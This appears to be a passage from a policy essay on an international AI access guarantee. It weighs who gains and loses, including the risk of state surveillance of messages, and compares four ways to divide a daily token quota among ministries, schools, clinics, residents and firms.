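Cheap general access arguably does most for people with the least expert help. A model that drafts contracts saves some money for a large company that already has lawyers and accountants, but it may give a market trader the first legal advice they have ever had.

Some evidence suggests that AI assistants can help workers who have less skill or less access to specialists. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,179 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as their employer introduced an AI assistant. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14% on average and by 34% among the newest and least skilled agents, but barely helped the experts. Clinicians at Penda Health's Nairobi clinics, who have far less specialist backup than those at a large hospital, also made fewer errors with an assistant.

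The agents and clinicians used the assistant for a defined task within their existing work, whereas the Kenyan entrepreneurs had to decide for themselves what to ask and what to do with the answers. A government that wants the guarantee to reduce inequality should therefore put much of the service inside clinics, schools and benefits offices rather than rely on handing out accounts.

That costs more than the tokens. Estonia's pilot year budget is €4 million, about €160 for each student and teacher, while the example state's whole AI bill is $18 per person. The cost per head would fall in a larger country, because one app and one trial can serve everyone, but teachers have to be trained school by school.

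### Who could lose

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, set aside inequality within countries, arguing that governments have stronger incentives to deal with it than with inequality between countries. That is plausible where the people who lose out can vote and organise, but less reassuring where the government benefits from their loss.

Local model developers would be the most obvious losers. The treaty would forbid their most ambitious work, and a subsidised foreign service would compete with the rest. Engineers who want to train frontier models would have to emigrate. But companies that build products with models would gain, and they usually far outnumber model developers. A state could reduce the developers' losses by paying them to write the national tests and adapt the guaranteed model.

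Service workers face a larger loss. The support agents who gained most from the assistant in the Philippines do work that a better model might do alone, and the country's outsourcing industry employed about 1.8 million people in 2024. Dennis and colleagues note the worry that AI's gains will go to owners of capital rather than workers. Refusing the guarantee wouldn't protect these jobs, because foreign clients can automate them from abroad, and it would leave the country with fewer of the benefits.

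Opponents of the government could lose the most, because the government could use the models to monitor private messages. A tenth of the example state's quota, ten billion tokens a day, is enough to read 100 million messages of 100 tokens each. That is ten messages per resident, at a cost of about $50,000 a day. The guarantee doesn't create this danger, since a government could do much of this with a free open-weight model, but it could supply the capacity cheaply.

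A ban on tracking people for their opinions would be hard to enforce, because the zero retention that protects a ministry from foreign spies also hides what the ministry is doing. The agreement could require the screening software to look for mass monitoring of private messages and alert the neutral auditor, but many governments would resist that. A simpler protection is to keep citizens' personal accounts off the state's gateway, since whoever runs the gateway can read the traffic. The provider could bill the government for total use without revealing who asked what.

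### Four ways to divide 100 billion tokens a day

The figures below assume that the example state has 500,000 public employees, 1.5 million pupils and 100,000 patient visits a day.

| Rule | Who gets the tokens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government first | At 100,000 tokens per employee, the state uses 50 billion and everyone else shares 50 billion | If agencies adopt agents and double their use, nothing is left |
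| Equal personal allowances | 10,000 tokens for each resident | Most may go unused, while heavy users run out |
| Vouchers for schools and clinics | 30 billion for pupils at 20,000 each, 5 billion for patients at 50,000 per visit | Workers and small firms get nothing from the vouchers |
| Auction to firms | All 100 billion to the highest bidders | Large companies get most of it |

Giving every resident an equal allowance seems fairest, but if only 6% claimed it, as in Malta, 94 billion of the 100 billion daily tokens would go unused. Under a strict take-or-pay contract, the state would still pay $470,000 a day for them. Dropping the course requirement would probably attract more people. The state could also let residents sell their shares, but at $5 per million tokens, each share is worth only about $18 a year.

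Malaysia has chosen a narrower group, offering free AI subscriptions to 100,000 people aged 18 to 30, according to The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026). At 50,000 tokens per person a day, a similar scheme would use only 5% of the example state's quota, but it would serve young adults, who are already among the heaviest AI users.

An auction wastes the least capacity, because firms bid only for what they expect to use. In normal times it would just recover the state's costs, since no firm would pay much more than the $5 commercial price. If bids rose to $9 in a shortage, the state would make $400,000 a day, but that is also when its clinics would most need the capacity. The range of bidders might also be narrow. BusinessNow.mt reported in November that 21.5% of Maltese businesses had adopted AI, slightly above the EU average.

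Vouchers for schools and clinics would take only 35 billion tokens on a school day, so a state could protect them and still have most of its quota left. It could cap government use at 25 billion, set aside 20 billion for people to claim as personal allowances, and auction the remaining 20 billion. Any unclaimed tokens, including the schools' share at weekends, could be auctioned as cheap capacity for jobs that can wait.

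The treaty shouldn't dictate how access is divided within the recipient state, because a state that has already given up frontier development would reasonably object to a foreign company deciding how much its schools get. The treaty could require the recipient government to publish how much each group uses. If the company's home government subsidises the service, it could fairly ask that a minimum share go to users outside the recipient's state administration.

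### Would the next government keep the agreement?

A 20-year guarantee would have to survive four or five elections in most democracies. Each new government will ask who would complain if it withdrew from the agreement.

If ministries take most of the quota, the agreement's main defenders will be officials. New ministers might be glad to inherit the tools, unless the previous government had used them against their party. Auctioning the quota would give banks and telecommunications companies a strong reason to lobby for the agreement, but an opposition could easily campaign against a treaty that gave up national AI development for their benefit. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982, and politicians who cut it have met fierce resistance. An AI allowance worth $18 a year won't inspire that loyalty. A service that people use every week is more likely to,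 because parents and patients would notice if an AI tutor or a clinic's assistant disappeared.

Secrecy makes an agreement less likely to last. Illum reports that Malta's government has refused to publish its agreement with OpenAI, citing commercial confidentiality, and has offered an opposition member of parliament only a confidential look. That may be tolerable for a one-year subscription, but politicians will find it easy to disown a promise lasting decades that they never had a chance to debate.

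Broad public use also weakens the recipient government's bargaining power when the price comes up for review, because the provider will know that the government can't leave without angering millions of people. The home government gains from this dependence because it wants the recipient's promise not to develop its own models to last. It therefore has a reason to help pay for schools' and clinics' use of the models, even in countries that could afford the full price. Covering half of their 35 billion tokens a day would cost it at most $32 million a year.
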